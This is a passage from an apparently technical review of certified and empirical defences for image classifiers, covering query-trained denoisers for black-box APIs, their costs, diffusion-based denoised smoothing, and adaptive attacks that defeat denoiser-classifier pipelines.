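The next advance was *DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a method for training networks with zeroth-order gradients. Its version of the defence has no autoencoder, so the denoiser sends the API a full-detail image. The method slightly changes the denoiser's weights, rather than the image, and measures the effect on the loss.

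Training a whole denoiser from queries alone would take far too many queries. Chen and colleagues first trained the denoiser for 90 passes with the pixel loss, which needs no queries. They then used a pruning method to find which weights mattered most, and nearly all the weights worth keeping were in the first and last layers. They tuned only the last layer, for 20 passes, with 1,152 queries per gradient estimate.

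On the ten-class ImageNet subset, DeepZero reached 61.80% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 43.13% for ZO-AE-DS and 68.87% for white-box denoised smoothing. It therefore closed almost three quarters of the gap between the two. On clean images, accuracy was 86.02% for DeepZero, 63.60% for ZO-AE-DS and 89.33% for white-box denoised smoothing.

It is unclear how much of the 61.80% came from the queries, because Chen and colleagues don't report how well the denoiser did after pixel training, before they tuned the last layer. Tuning one layer for 20 passes at a low learning rate may have changed little, in which case most of the result came from a denoiser that never used the target. A defender should measure the pixel-trained denoiser on the target first, since that takes only the certification queries and may show that further training isn't worth paying for.

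### A U-Net denoiser and disputed baselines

In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023), Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues replaced the DnCNN denoiser used by Zhang and colleagues with a U-Net. DnCNN is a stack of convolutional layers that all work at the full image size, whereas a U-Net processes the image at several sizes. Their U-Net predicts a correction, which they add to the noisy image. They call the method ZO-RUDS when it uses the U-Net alone with random directions, and ZO-AE-RUDS when it adds an autoencoder and coordinate-wise estimates.

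They also changed the loss to combine the cross-entropy between the target's outputs for the clean and denoised images with the cosine similarity and maximum mean discrepancy between those outputs. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clean and denoised images as two groups, and is small when the target's outputs for the groups have similar distributions.

The next table compares the certified accuracy (%) that the two papers report on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. Both use a ResNet-110 as the target.

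| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Verma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise | 41.19 | 43.23 |
| Denoised smoothing, true gradients | 30.22 | 40.89 |
| Denoised smoothing with autoencoder, true gradients | 38.50 | 46.45 |
| Denoised smoothing, surrogates | – | 18.20 |
| ZO-DS | 5.06 | 5.01 |
| ZO-AE-DS | 35.50 | 33.21 |
| ZO-RUDS | – | 38.31 |
| ZO-AE-RUDS | – | 42.90 |

The two sets of baseline results differ most for white-box denoised smoothing, which uses true gradients. The gap there is almost 11 points, and the 40.89% from Verma and colleagues is close to the 41% that Salman and colleagues originally published. This gap changes which method ranks higher, because ZO-AE-DS beats white-box denoised smoothing by five points in the results of Zhang and colleagues but is almost eight points behind in those of Verma and colleagues. Comparisons are safer within one column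 than across the two.

In the second column, training from queries beat training on surrogates at radius 0.5, by 15 points for ZO-AE-DS and almost 25 for ZO-AE-RUDS. However, the surrogate-trained denoiser had higher clean accuracy than ZO-AE-DS (74.89% against 70.90%) and was slightly ahead of it at radius 0.75 (14.39% against 12.45%). ZO-AE-RUDS was ahead of both throughout.

The advantage may be smaller on other datasets. In Salman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a surrogate-trained denoiser came within two points of a matched one at this radius, so perfect gradients from the target would have added little.

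The new denoiser seems to account for less of the improvement than the new loss. With cross-entropy as the only loss, ZO-AE-RUDS certified 36.01% at radius 0.5, about three points more than ZO-AE-DS. The added loss terms raised this to 42.90%. API customers may be unable to compute the maximum mean discrepancy, because its formula uses the target's "features". If these are internal activations and not output scores, most commercial services would not supply them.

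Other details make the results of Verma and colleagues less certain:

- Their coordinate-wise formula changes each value both up and down. At the same nominal setting of 192, this takes 384 queries, about twice as many as ZO-AE-DS.
- ZO-AE-RUDS certified 44.29% of images at radius 0.5 with a setting of 100, but only 42.90% with 192. At radius 0.75, it scored 30.23% with a setting of 20 and 23.21% with 192. Extra queries should not make a denoiser worse, so the runs may have differed in some other way, or the results may vary a lot from run to run.
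- ZO-RUDS estimates gradients in all 3,072 dimensions, yet scores 38.31% where ZO-DS scores 5.01%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to lower gradient variance, which they measured at about a third of DnCNN's. A threefold reduction is what tripling the queries would achieve, and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues almost ten times as many queries added less than five points. Something else must have contributed, possibly the loss, or the fact that the U-Net has to learn only a correction.

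The noise level is also unclear. Both papers give it as σ² = 0.25, which means σ = 0.5, but the results suggest σ = 0.25. Verma and colleagues label their tests on other classifiers σ = 0.25, and those scores (43.66% for a VGG-16 and 43.87% for a vision transformer) are close to the 42.90% in their main results. In their table for σ = 0.5, ZO-AE-RUDS scores 32.37% and ZO-AE-DS 25.67%. Zhang and colleagues report 35.50% for ZO-AE-DS, which is much closer to the 33.21% in Verma and colleagues' main results than to 25.67%, so they probably used σ = 0.25 too.

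This is an inference from the results. Anyone repeating the experiment should confirm the noise setting in the code that Zhang and colleagues released before training, since the wrong choice would double or halve the noise. The value also affects how to read the results at radius 0.75. At σ = 0.25, every method would do poorly at that radius, because it is close to the limit of about 0.80 for 10,000 noisy copies.

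### What the queries would cost

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. ZO-AE-DS makes 193 calls for each image in each pass, and training from scratch takes 600 passes:

50,000 × 193 × 600 = 5.79 billion calls

Labelling the clean images adds a negligible 50,000 calls. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Clarifai service it tested charges $0.0032 per request. At that rate, training one denoiser at one noise level would cost about $18.5 million. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) spent $9.70 to label 8,100 test images with a Clarifai model, or about $0.0012 each. At that rate, the total would be about $7 million. Neither estimate allows for volume discounts.

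The next table uses the higher price. Accuracy is certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, from the experiments of Zhang and colleagues (2022).

| Training method | Calls per image per pass | Passes | Total calls | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS, 192 random directions | 193 | 600 | 5.79 billion | $18.5 million | 5.06% |
| ZO-AE-DS, 20 random directions | 21 | 600 | 0.63 billion | $2.0 million | 17.85% |
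| ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates, after pixel training | 193 | 200 | 1.93 billion | $6.2 million | 26.26% |
| ZO-AE-DS, 192 coordinates, from scratch | 193 | 600 | 5.79 billion | $18.5 million | 35.50% |

DeepZero's shorter training costs less but is still expensive. The ten-class ImageNet subset of Zhang and colleagues has 38,472 training images. If Chen and colleagues used the same images, 20 passes over them at 1,153 calls per image would take about 890 million calls and cost $2.8 million.

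Training from queries would also be slow. At 1,000 calls per second, 5.79 billion calls would take 67 days, and the provider might update the model before training finished. Surrogate training sends the target no queries until the final test.

Zhang and colleagues did not pay these prices, because they ran the target on their own hardware and treated its weights as unknown. One pass of ZO-AE-DS took about 29 minutes on a single RTX A6000 graphics processor, compared with about one minute for denoised smoothing with true gradients. At 29 minutes each, 600 passes take about 12 days, which is manageable. The method could be useful where, for example, a hospital refuses to release a diagnostic model's weights but lets a defender query it freely on the hospital's own computers.

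### Why top labels are not enough

Query-based training depends on small changes in the target's scores. Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9000, and increasing one number in the code by 0.005 raises this to 0.9009. The cross-entropy loss falls by about 0.001, and dividing by 0.005 gives a slope of −0.2, which can be used to train the denoiser.

If the API returns only the top label, nearly every estimated slope is zero because the label rarely changes. When it does, an error count jumps from 0 to 1, and dividing by 0.005 gives a slope of 200. Slopes that are mostly zero and occasionally huge are almost useless for training.

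Counting labels over many noisy copies gives a graded score, but the count has to be very precise. To tell 90.00% from 90.09%, the defender would need over 200,000 independent copies for each measurement to make the random error as small as the difference. With 193 measurements per image, that comes to over 38 million copies, which is impractical. A larger step would make the difference easier to detect, but the estimate of the slope near the image would be less accurate.

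Even when an API returns scores, they may be too coarse or too noisy to estimate the slope. If a service rounded its scores to whole percentages, both results in the example would be 90% and the estimated slope would again be zero. Random variation in the replies is just as harmful, because the calculation divides it by the same small step. If the loss varies by 0.001 between identical queries, the estimated slope can be off by 0.2, as large as the slope itself. A defender can check for this variation by sending the same image ten times before starting.

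Truncated label lists are also a problem because the correct label is most likely to be missing when an image is badly denoised, which is when the defender most needs a gradient.

### Newer ways to save queries

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of queries mostly by calculating gradients on a local model. Those described here were all built to adapt a hidden model to new data, and none was tested against adversarial attacks. For language models, *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses a statistical model of the target's behaviour to choose which queries to send.

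For images, *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* introduces AReS, which sends each training image to the API once and records the probabilities. It then trains a single linear layer on top of a frozen local network to reproduce those probabilities, and all further training uses exact gradients from this local model. In a test on satellite photographs with Clarifai, AReS reached 83.2% accuracy for about $0.20, while BlackVIP, a zeroth-order method, reached 72.1% for $67.30.

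The results on GPT-4o raise doubts about zeroth-order training in general. Without adaptation, GPT-4o labelled 59.4% of the satellite images correctly. BlackVIP raised this to only 60.1%, at a cost of $101, and another zeroth-order method lowered it slightly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues suggest that small changes to the input have little effect on such a model. This stability is good in a classifier, but it makes finite differences too small to be of much use, and a denoiser trained from queries to GPT-4o would probably have the same problem.

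AReS itself reached 87.2% in that test, but its final answers come from the local network, so it doesn't help a customer who wants to protect the API's own answers. A defender could still borrow its first step, which fits a surrogate to the target. For CIFAR-10's training set, that step would take 50,000 calls and cost $160 at the higher Clarifai price. The defender should include denoised images among the queries, since a surrogate fitted only to clean photographs may not make the target's mistakes on denoised ones.

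*Adapting in the Dark* gives a reason for caution about gradients from local surrogate models. It used temporary access to the weights of target vision transformers to compare their gradients with those of a smaller transformer. The cosine similarity was about 0.0006, so the gradients were practically unrelated. The objective was to make predictions more confident rather than to keep them stable, and denoisers trained on surrogates do help other classifiers. Still, the result suggests that any single surrogate gradient is a poor substitute for the target's, and that the benefit builds up over many images and steps.

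Their method, BETA, mixes the two models' predictions with a weight α, usually 0.4 for the local model:

p = α · p_local + (1 − α) · p_target

BETA learns a frame of pixels to add around the image. It computes the loss on a mixture of the local model's and the API's predictions but sends the gradient only through the local model, so each image needs one API call. On ImageNet pictures with severely altered contrast, BETA raised a transformer's accuracy from 32.6% to 53.4%, while three zeroth-order methods lowered it to between 4.1% and 26.8%. On Clarifai, BETA gained 5.2 points for $0.40, while a zeroth-order method needed over $100 for a similar gain. The zeroth-order methods had no correct labels to guide them and tended to become confident in wrong answers. Stability training is less prone to this because it uses the clean image's label as a fixed target.

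A defender could try the same mixture with the stability loss. With y as the label of the clean image, the gradient would be

−α ∇p_local(y) / (α · p_local(y) + (1 − α) · p_target(y))

The target's score appears only in the denominator, so it changes how much each image counts, while the direction of the update comes entirely from the local model. If α is 0.4 and the local model gives the label a probability of 0.5, an image that the target scores at 0.1 counts 2.8 times as much as one it scores at 0.9. Training would concentrate on images that the target gets wrong. It would take one call per image per pass, so twenty passes over CIFAR-10 would take a million calls and cost $3,200, which is cheap compared with ZO-AE-DS.

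## Using a general denoiser trained without any classifier

Training a denoiser from queries can cost millions of dollars, and surrogate training on ImageNet takes about two days on four graphics processors. A defender may be able to skip both by downloading a diffusion model trained to generate images. Its training uses no classifier, so it isn't fitted to any particular target. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model protected a classifier about as well as a denoiser trained for that classifier, and much better than a reused denoiser. Guidance from a classifier can add a few points as an optional second stage.

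### Denoising in one step

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with random noise. At timestep t, its training example is

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where x is the clean picture and ε is standard normal noise. As t rises, α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so the picture fades and the noise takes over. The model learns to estimate the noise, which also gives an estimate of the clean picture. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps.

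Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used such a model as the denoiser in denoised smoothing:

1. Find the timestep whose noise matches the smoothing noise, using σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
2. Add noise δ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t. The rescaling is necessary because smoothing adds noise to a full-strength picture, while the model expects a faded one.
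3. Run the model once and take its estimate of the clean picture.
4. Classify the estimate. Repeat with fresh noise and count the votes as usual.

These models take colour values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5. Then α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and the defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.894. Halving a radius computed on the model's scale gives the radius on the usual scale.

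Running the model only once saves hundreds of steps per copy and also suits the task better. Each step of the usual generation process adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and the model replaces it with invented detail. Carlini and colleagues found that at σ = 1.0, one step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while the full process gave sharper ones that sometimes showed a different object.

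A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this problem. It raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0, but only from 81.3% to 85.0% at σ = 0.25. The sampler needs 35 runs of the model for each noisy copy, which is hard to justify for the smaller gain at low noise.

### Certified results on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT-large, a transformer that correctly labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did not train either model. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The third column shows the best result at each radius among earlier methods that train the classifier itself for smoothing.

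| L2 radius | Matched denoiser, ResNet-50 (Salman and colleagues) | Best classifier trained for smoothing | One-step diffusion, BEiT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | – | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | – | 23.4 | 13.1 |

Carlini and colleagues describe their method as the best up to radius 2, but in these figures its lead over specially trained classifiers disappears by radius 1.5. At radius 3 it is ten points behind. They suspect that when the noise is very heavy, the model adds content that wasn't in the original image, so the result starts to resemble another class.

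*Dual Randomized Smoothing* still builds its base classifiers from diffusion denoisers, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends testing of the approach to other noise levels, attacks and tasks.

### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

The 38-point lead over Salman and colleagues at radius 0.5 comes from a comparison in which both the classifier and the denoiser differ. BEiT-large was trained on more images than a ResNet-50 and is far more accurate without added noise.

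CIFAR-10 allows a better comparison because *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* put a diffusion model in front of a ResNet-110, the architecture Salman and colleagues had used. Carlini and colleagues put the same diffusion model in front of a WideResNet-28-10 and a ViT. All the classifiers below are frozen, and the figures are percent certified accuracy.

| Denoiser | Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
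|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, reused | ResNet-110 | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Custom, matched | ResNet-110 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion | ResNet-110 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion | ViT | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

With the ResNet-110, the diffusion model beat the matched denoiser by three to five points. It had never been trained with that classifier, so it counts as a reused denoiser, and its share of gain kept is between 1.09 and 1.21. Because the test used only 500 images, each figure is uncertain by about four points, and the lead over the matched denoiser could be due to chance. The diffusion model's 25-point lead over the reused custom denoiser at radius 0.5 is too large to be explained that way.

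Better classifiers account for most of the remaining improvement. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 22 points higher for the diffusion model with a ViT than for the matched denoiser with a ResNet-110. Changing the denoiser accounts for about four of those points. Moving to the WideResNet adds 10.5, and moving to the ViT, pretrained on a larger set of images, adds another 7.3. Carlini and colleagues also certified with ten times as many noisy copies, which slightly favours the last two rows. A defender who cannot change the classifier should therefore expect a gain of about four points rather than 22.

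The choice of denoiser mattered more in a test on handwritten digits, again with one frozen classifier. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 92.4% with a custom denoiser and 93.4% with a diffusion model. At radius 1.25, it was 71.2% with the custom denoiser and 89.0% with the diffusion model.

No comparable test separates the two effects on ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* used the same diffusion model with a smaller transformer, BEiT-v2 base, and certified 62% of 100 images at radius 0.5. BEiT-large reached 67.8% at the same noise level, but that difference is well within sampling error for such a small test.

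### Why training on many noise levels helps

To find out why a diffusion model works better than a simple denoiser, Carlini and colleagues trained seven denoisers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise used in training. They kept the ViT fixed and measured how often it labelled denoised images correctly. The table shows this accuracy, in percent, for three of the training regimes.

| Noise used in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
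|---|---|---|---|
| The test level only | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| All three test levels | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| The full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

The first row matches how Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers. A denoiser trained this way also performs poorly at other noise levels. The version trained at σ = 0.25 reached only 16.2% at σ = 0.5.

These accuracies were measured on single noisy copies and are not certified results, but they suggest that anyone who still needs a custom denoiser could get a better one with little effort by training a single network on a range of noise levels instead of several networks on one level each. That network could also serve every σ the defender wants to try.

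### What a frozen classifier still loses

A denoised picture is never quite a clean one. If ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise, measured on the same scale as ε, the output of the single step is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

so any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. The classifier then has to label images unlike those it learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* measured this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the distance from the original grew steadily with σ.

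Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images shows roughly how much the mismatch lowers certified accuracy. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 45.2% to 57.0% for the ResNet-110, from 55.7% to 63.8% for the WideResNet, and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the ViT. The ViT gained least because it already handled denoised images better. Fine-tuning the ResNet-110 on the noise patterns that misled it most raised its certified accuracy to 62.8%. For BEiT-v2 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 62% to 68% with the first kind of fine-tuning and to 74% with the second, again on 100 images.

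An API customer can't make these changes, but the figures are still a rough guide to how much adapting the denoiser instead could help, at least for an ordinary convolutional network. They aren't a strict limit, because a retrained classifier may learn to classify blurred images that no denoiser could restore.

According to *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), some denoised images no longer show the original object, so fine-tuning on every image teaches the classifier to give these the wrong label. Guidance from a surrogate has a related problem, because the stability loss still rewards the old label when noise has wiped out the object.

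Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, address this difficulty by fine-tuning the diffusion model to give consistent outputs when the original image is recoverable and varied outputs when it is not. Without this fine-tuning, the model can be confidently wrong, for example by turning every noisy copy into the class that usually appears against a certain background. Varied outputs split the vote, so the pipeline can abstain.

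They also use one diffusion model at several noise levels. The pipeline votes at the largest σ first, accepts the answer if its share of the votes passes a threshold, and otherwise tries the next smaller σ. The certificate must also account for an attacker pushing an earlier, noisier vote over the threshold with a different label. In one of their tests, the two changes together raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. The voting procedure needs only top labels, so an API customer could use it without fine-tuning.

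In the reuse tests in *ADBM*, fine-tuning a diffusion model with guidance from a different classifier added about four points of accuracy under attack, which is the clearest measure of what surrogate guidance adds. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* says the stability loss should also improve certified results, but adapts the classifier instead because the loss would take too much compute for a large diffusion model.

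### Two general purifiers from 2026

Diffusion models are also used as purifiers, which offer no certificate. *NADD* adds much more noise than earlier purifiers to hide the perturbation, so it has to keep the restored picture from changing class. During the early denoising steps, it pulls the picture towards a random point at a set distance from the input. It keeps this distance because the input may be attacked. When the researchers continued the pull until the end, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation.

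*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EditorClean, a tool for testing whether someone can remove the perturbations that artists add to pictures to stop AI systems from editing them. Its ImageNet test is a side experiment. EditorClean adapts FLUX.1-fill-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image-editing model, by instructing it to redraw the same scene without the noise. The adaptation used about 2,000 images and took about four hours on one RTX 3090 GPU.

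| | NADD | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | AutoAttack, aimed at purifier and classifier | AutoAttack, aimed at the classifier alone |
| Largest change per colour value | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Classifier | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Attacked images | 512 | 1,024 |
| Clean accuracy | 76.23% | 69.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 44.23% | 65.6% |
| Time per image | 1.08 seconds (H100) | about 1 minute (RTX 3090) |

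The two robust accuracies can't be ranked. For DiffPure on ImageNet, with the same limit on the perturbation, *NADD* reports 38.71% and *Purify Once, Edit Freely* reports 63.2%. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the attack, and it is larger than the gap between the two new purifiers.

In its own test, EditorClean did slightly better than DiffPure. The undefended ResNet-50 labelled 78.5% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Purifying with EditorClean lowered accuracy on clean images by 9.5 points, and the attack lowered it by only another 3.4 points. Against an attacker who ignores the purifier, most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the purifier damaging the image.

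The *NADD* result comes from a harder test but may still be too high. The ImageNet figure is for AutoAttack alone, and on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, the purifier's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack but only 59.52% under a gradient attack that averages over the purifier's randomness. The researchers also call for tests against attackers who exploit the details of their method. The 2.1-point lead over the previous best purifier is smaller than the sampling error for 512 images, which is about four points either way.

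*NADD* offers some evidence on how a denoiser performs when the classifier changes. Under the same gradient attack, accuracy was 60.01% with a WideResNet-70-16, almost the same as with the smaller network. However, the two classifiers are closely related, so this was an easy test.

### Costs and risks of a general denoiser

A diffusion model saves training time and doesn't change the number of API calls, but it makes every prediction slower. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' pipeline processed 825 images per second on an A100 GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. At that rate, 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch.

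The denoiser's training images may not resemble the target classifier's. Carlini and colleagues state that denoised smoothing requires the denoised images to be close to those the classifier was trained on. Their diffusion models met this condition easily because they were also trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of the experiments above used medical scans or satellite photographs. A denoiser trained on everyday photographs could smooth away a small lesion, or replace a field pattern with something closer to fabric, and the result might still look convincing.

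Training a new diffusion model for such a domain can be expensive. *NADD* retrained an ImageNet model on 64 H100 GPUs for 917,000 steps of 2,048 images each. A smaller model would cost less, but a hospital might still do better with a simple pixel-trained denoiser.

Even in a familiar domain, the denoiser changes details. With BEiT-large, clean accuracy fell from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. A certificate doesn't protect against such errors. If the denoiser turns nearly every noisy copy of a wolf into a husky, the pipeline will certify "husky" with a large radius. Anyone who needs to inspect the image should see the original, not the denoised version.

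### When to add guidance from a surrogate

If a public diffusion model covers the target's kind of image, the defender should test it at σ = 0.25 or 0.5 before training anything. Testing 100 denoised copies of each of 100 clean images takes 10,000 queries, which cost $32 at the higher Clarifai price. For each image, the defender records how many copies get the same label as the clean original. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires at least 84% of the copies to match, since Φ(1) = 0.84, and slightly more to allow for sampling error.

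When most images pass, further training isn't worth the cost. When many fail, someone should look at the failed copies:

- If they still show the right object and a surrogate mislabels them too, fine-tuning the diffusion model through that surrogate with the stability loss is worth trying. Updating a small set of added weights, as Zhao and colleagues did with FLUX, might keep this affordable, though they did not use a classifier's loss.
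- If the object has changed or vanished, the defender should lower σ or find a denoiser trained on more suitable images, because a surrogate cannot supply detail that the noise has destroyed.
- If the copies look right and the surrogate labels them correctly, that surrogate is unsuitable, and the general denoiser should stay as it is.

If no suitable diffusion model is available, the defender should use a pixel-trained denoiser, train it over a range of noise levels and run the same test. Guidance will probably matter more here, as it did for Salman and colleagues on ImageNet.

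## Attacks on the denoiser and classifier together

A defender who uses a public diffusion model doesn't have to train a denoiser, but an attacker can download the same model. The attacker can then mount an adaptive attack, which searches for perturbations that still fool the classifier after denoising. Such attacks reduced the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues to 0% accuracy and removed much of the robustness reported for diffusion purifiers.

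### Three kinds of attacker

The weakest attacker ignores the denoiser, computes a perturbation on the bare classifier or a similar public one, and submits the result. Accuracy under such attacks shows only whether the denoiser removes perturbations that were not designed to survive it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, consider this kind of security useless in practice because any serious attacker would allow for a possible defence. They argue that even in a black-box test, the attacker may know that a defence exists and lack only its exact parameters.

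A more capable attacker queries the whole service as if it were one model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe two ways to use the replies. The attacker can train a copy of the service on them and compute perturbations on the copy, as in the attacks on DBMA. The attacker can also search for a perturbation using the service's outputs directly, without a copy, but this is slower for each image.

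The direct method also works when part of the pipeline has no usable gradient. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tried it on an ImageNet classifier protected by JPEG compression. They estimated gradients from random changes to the image, much as a defender does in zeroth-order training. Attacks computed without the compression reduced accuracy to 15%, and theirs reduced it to 0%, with changes of at most 2 levels out of 255. Query-based tests can show how a service holds up against a given number of queries or a copy of a given quality, but more queries or a better copy might still break it.

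The strongest attacker has the weights of both the denoiser and the classifier. An ordinary neural denoiser and its classifier form one differentiable network, so the attacker can run PGD's repeated gradient steps through both. A claim that the pipeline itself is robust needs this test. Uesato and colleagues define "obscurity" as the difference between a model's true risk and the risk measured with a particular attack. A model with high obscurity has many nearby harmful perturbations that the attack misses.

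### First place in 2017, defeat in 2018

In its 2017 NIPS competition, Google Brain tested each of 156 attacks on each of 107 defences. Of the attacks, 65 tried to produce a particular wrong label. The organisers used 5,000 unpublished images and let attackers change each colour value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255. Attackers had to fool unknown classifiers without querying them, so they could not adapt their perturbations to a particular denoiser.

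The entry from Liao and colleagues, which used the feature loss, won with an average score of 95.3%, but its accuracy was 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The highest worst-case accuracy of any defence was 53.6%, from an entry that ranked 24th on average score. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that a model with high average accuracy could still fail if an attacker found the right perturbations.

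Athalye and Carlini soon showed that an attacker could easily find inputs that fool the denoiser and classifier together. They ran standard PGD through both, using the guided denoiser's published code and weights. Changes of at most 4/255 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0%, and every attempt to make the classifier return a chosen label succeeded. Uesato and colleagues had already reached 0% with changes of only 2/255. The same pipeline had kept 75% accuracy under attacks computed on the classifier alone.

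Later attacks beat the winning entry even without using the denoiser. For a follow-up contest with a limit of 32/255, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, tested three attacks on it:

- A one-step attack on Inception v3 fooled it on 18.6% of images.
- An iterative attack on eight classifiers, based on the winning attack from 2017, fooled it on 69.9%.
- A network trained to generate perturbations fooled it on every image.

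These perturbations could be twice as large as the largest in 2017, and two of the entry's four classifiers were among the eight that the attackers used. The results therefore don't contradict the original score, but they show that it depended on the attacks available at the time. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports average success rates above 90% against nine defences, including the guided denoiser.

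### Which reuse results still count

Liao and colleagues' denoiser kept 97% of its gain when reused on a ResNet, but the attacks in that test ignored the denoiser. Neither 2018 evaluation reports a separate result for the reused pair. That pair is just as differentiable as the original, so there is no reason to expect it to do better. If the undefended, matched and reused accuracies were all 0%, the share of gain kept would be 0/0, because there would be no protection to transfer.

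The reused denoiser could still help against someone who recycles old attack images, but the experiment does not show that it is secure. The same caution applies to *DISCO* and to Chen and Lu's denoiser. Better evidence for reuse comes from Salman and colleagues' certified results and from *ADBM* and *AMRM-Pure*, which attacked the denoiser and classifier together.

### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

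DiffPure is harder to attack than the guided denoiser because it runs many denoising steps and adds fresh random noise. The usual way to compute its exact gradient stores every step, which takes too much memory, so early evaluations used approximations. The table shows how its measured accuracy fell as attacks improved. All three figures are for CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and changes of up to 8/255.

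| Evaluation | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original DiffPure paper | Approximate | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* (2023) | Approximate, with an extra loss on the intermediate steps | 46.88% |
| Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* | Exact | 42.75% |

A further re-estimate, cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), was 45.83%.

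Du and colleagues save the image and the random noise at each step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the computing time. They also tried a common shortcut, which computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. DiffPure's accuracy was 86.08% under the shortcut and 41.76% under PGD with exact gradients, so more than half of its apparent robustness was due to a poor attack.

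Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. When Du and colleagues passed *DiffAttack*'s images through the purifier 50 times and combined the predictions, accuracy was 61.57%, above the published 46.88%. Some of those images had fooled the classifier only on an unlucky run. They also used 50 runs per image to measure the 42.75% accuracy under their own attack, so that figure doesn't have this problem.

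Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure on ImageNet using exact gradients and pixel changes of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, whereas the original DiffPure paper reported 40.93% and 44.39%. They attacked each classifier separately, so the figures show how well one purifier protects two classifiers, but not whether one attack fools both. Each test used only 100 images, so the 12-point difference between the classifiers could be partly chance.

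They also found that reusing a purifier across datasets can greatly reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion purifier trained on the same dataset kept 35.48% accuracy. One trained on CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, kept 37.89%, but one trained on a dataset called FOOD kept only 7.65%. The weaker shortcut attack made this difference look much smaller, with 43.33% for the CINIC-10 purifier and 36.86% for the FOOD one. This is a reason to doubt the small losses that *DISCO* reported after changing datasets, since it used an even weaker kind of attack.

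*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on attacked images for a purifier with no unpredictable randomness. The attacker knew everything about the purifier, including the seed of its random number generator, but used approximate gradients like those of the shortcut attack. Until someone repeats the test with exact gradients, the figure is weak evidence of an improvement over DiffPure.

Stopping an attack early also overstates robustness. Lin and colleagues attacked two diffusion purifiers for web-shop pages, using gradients through every denoising step. When they ran the attack longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for the other.

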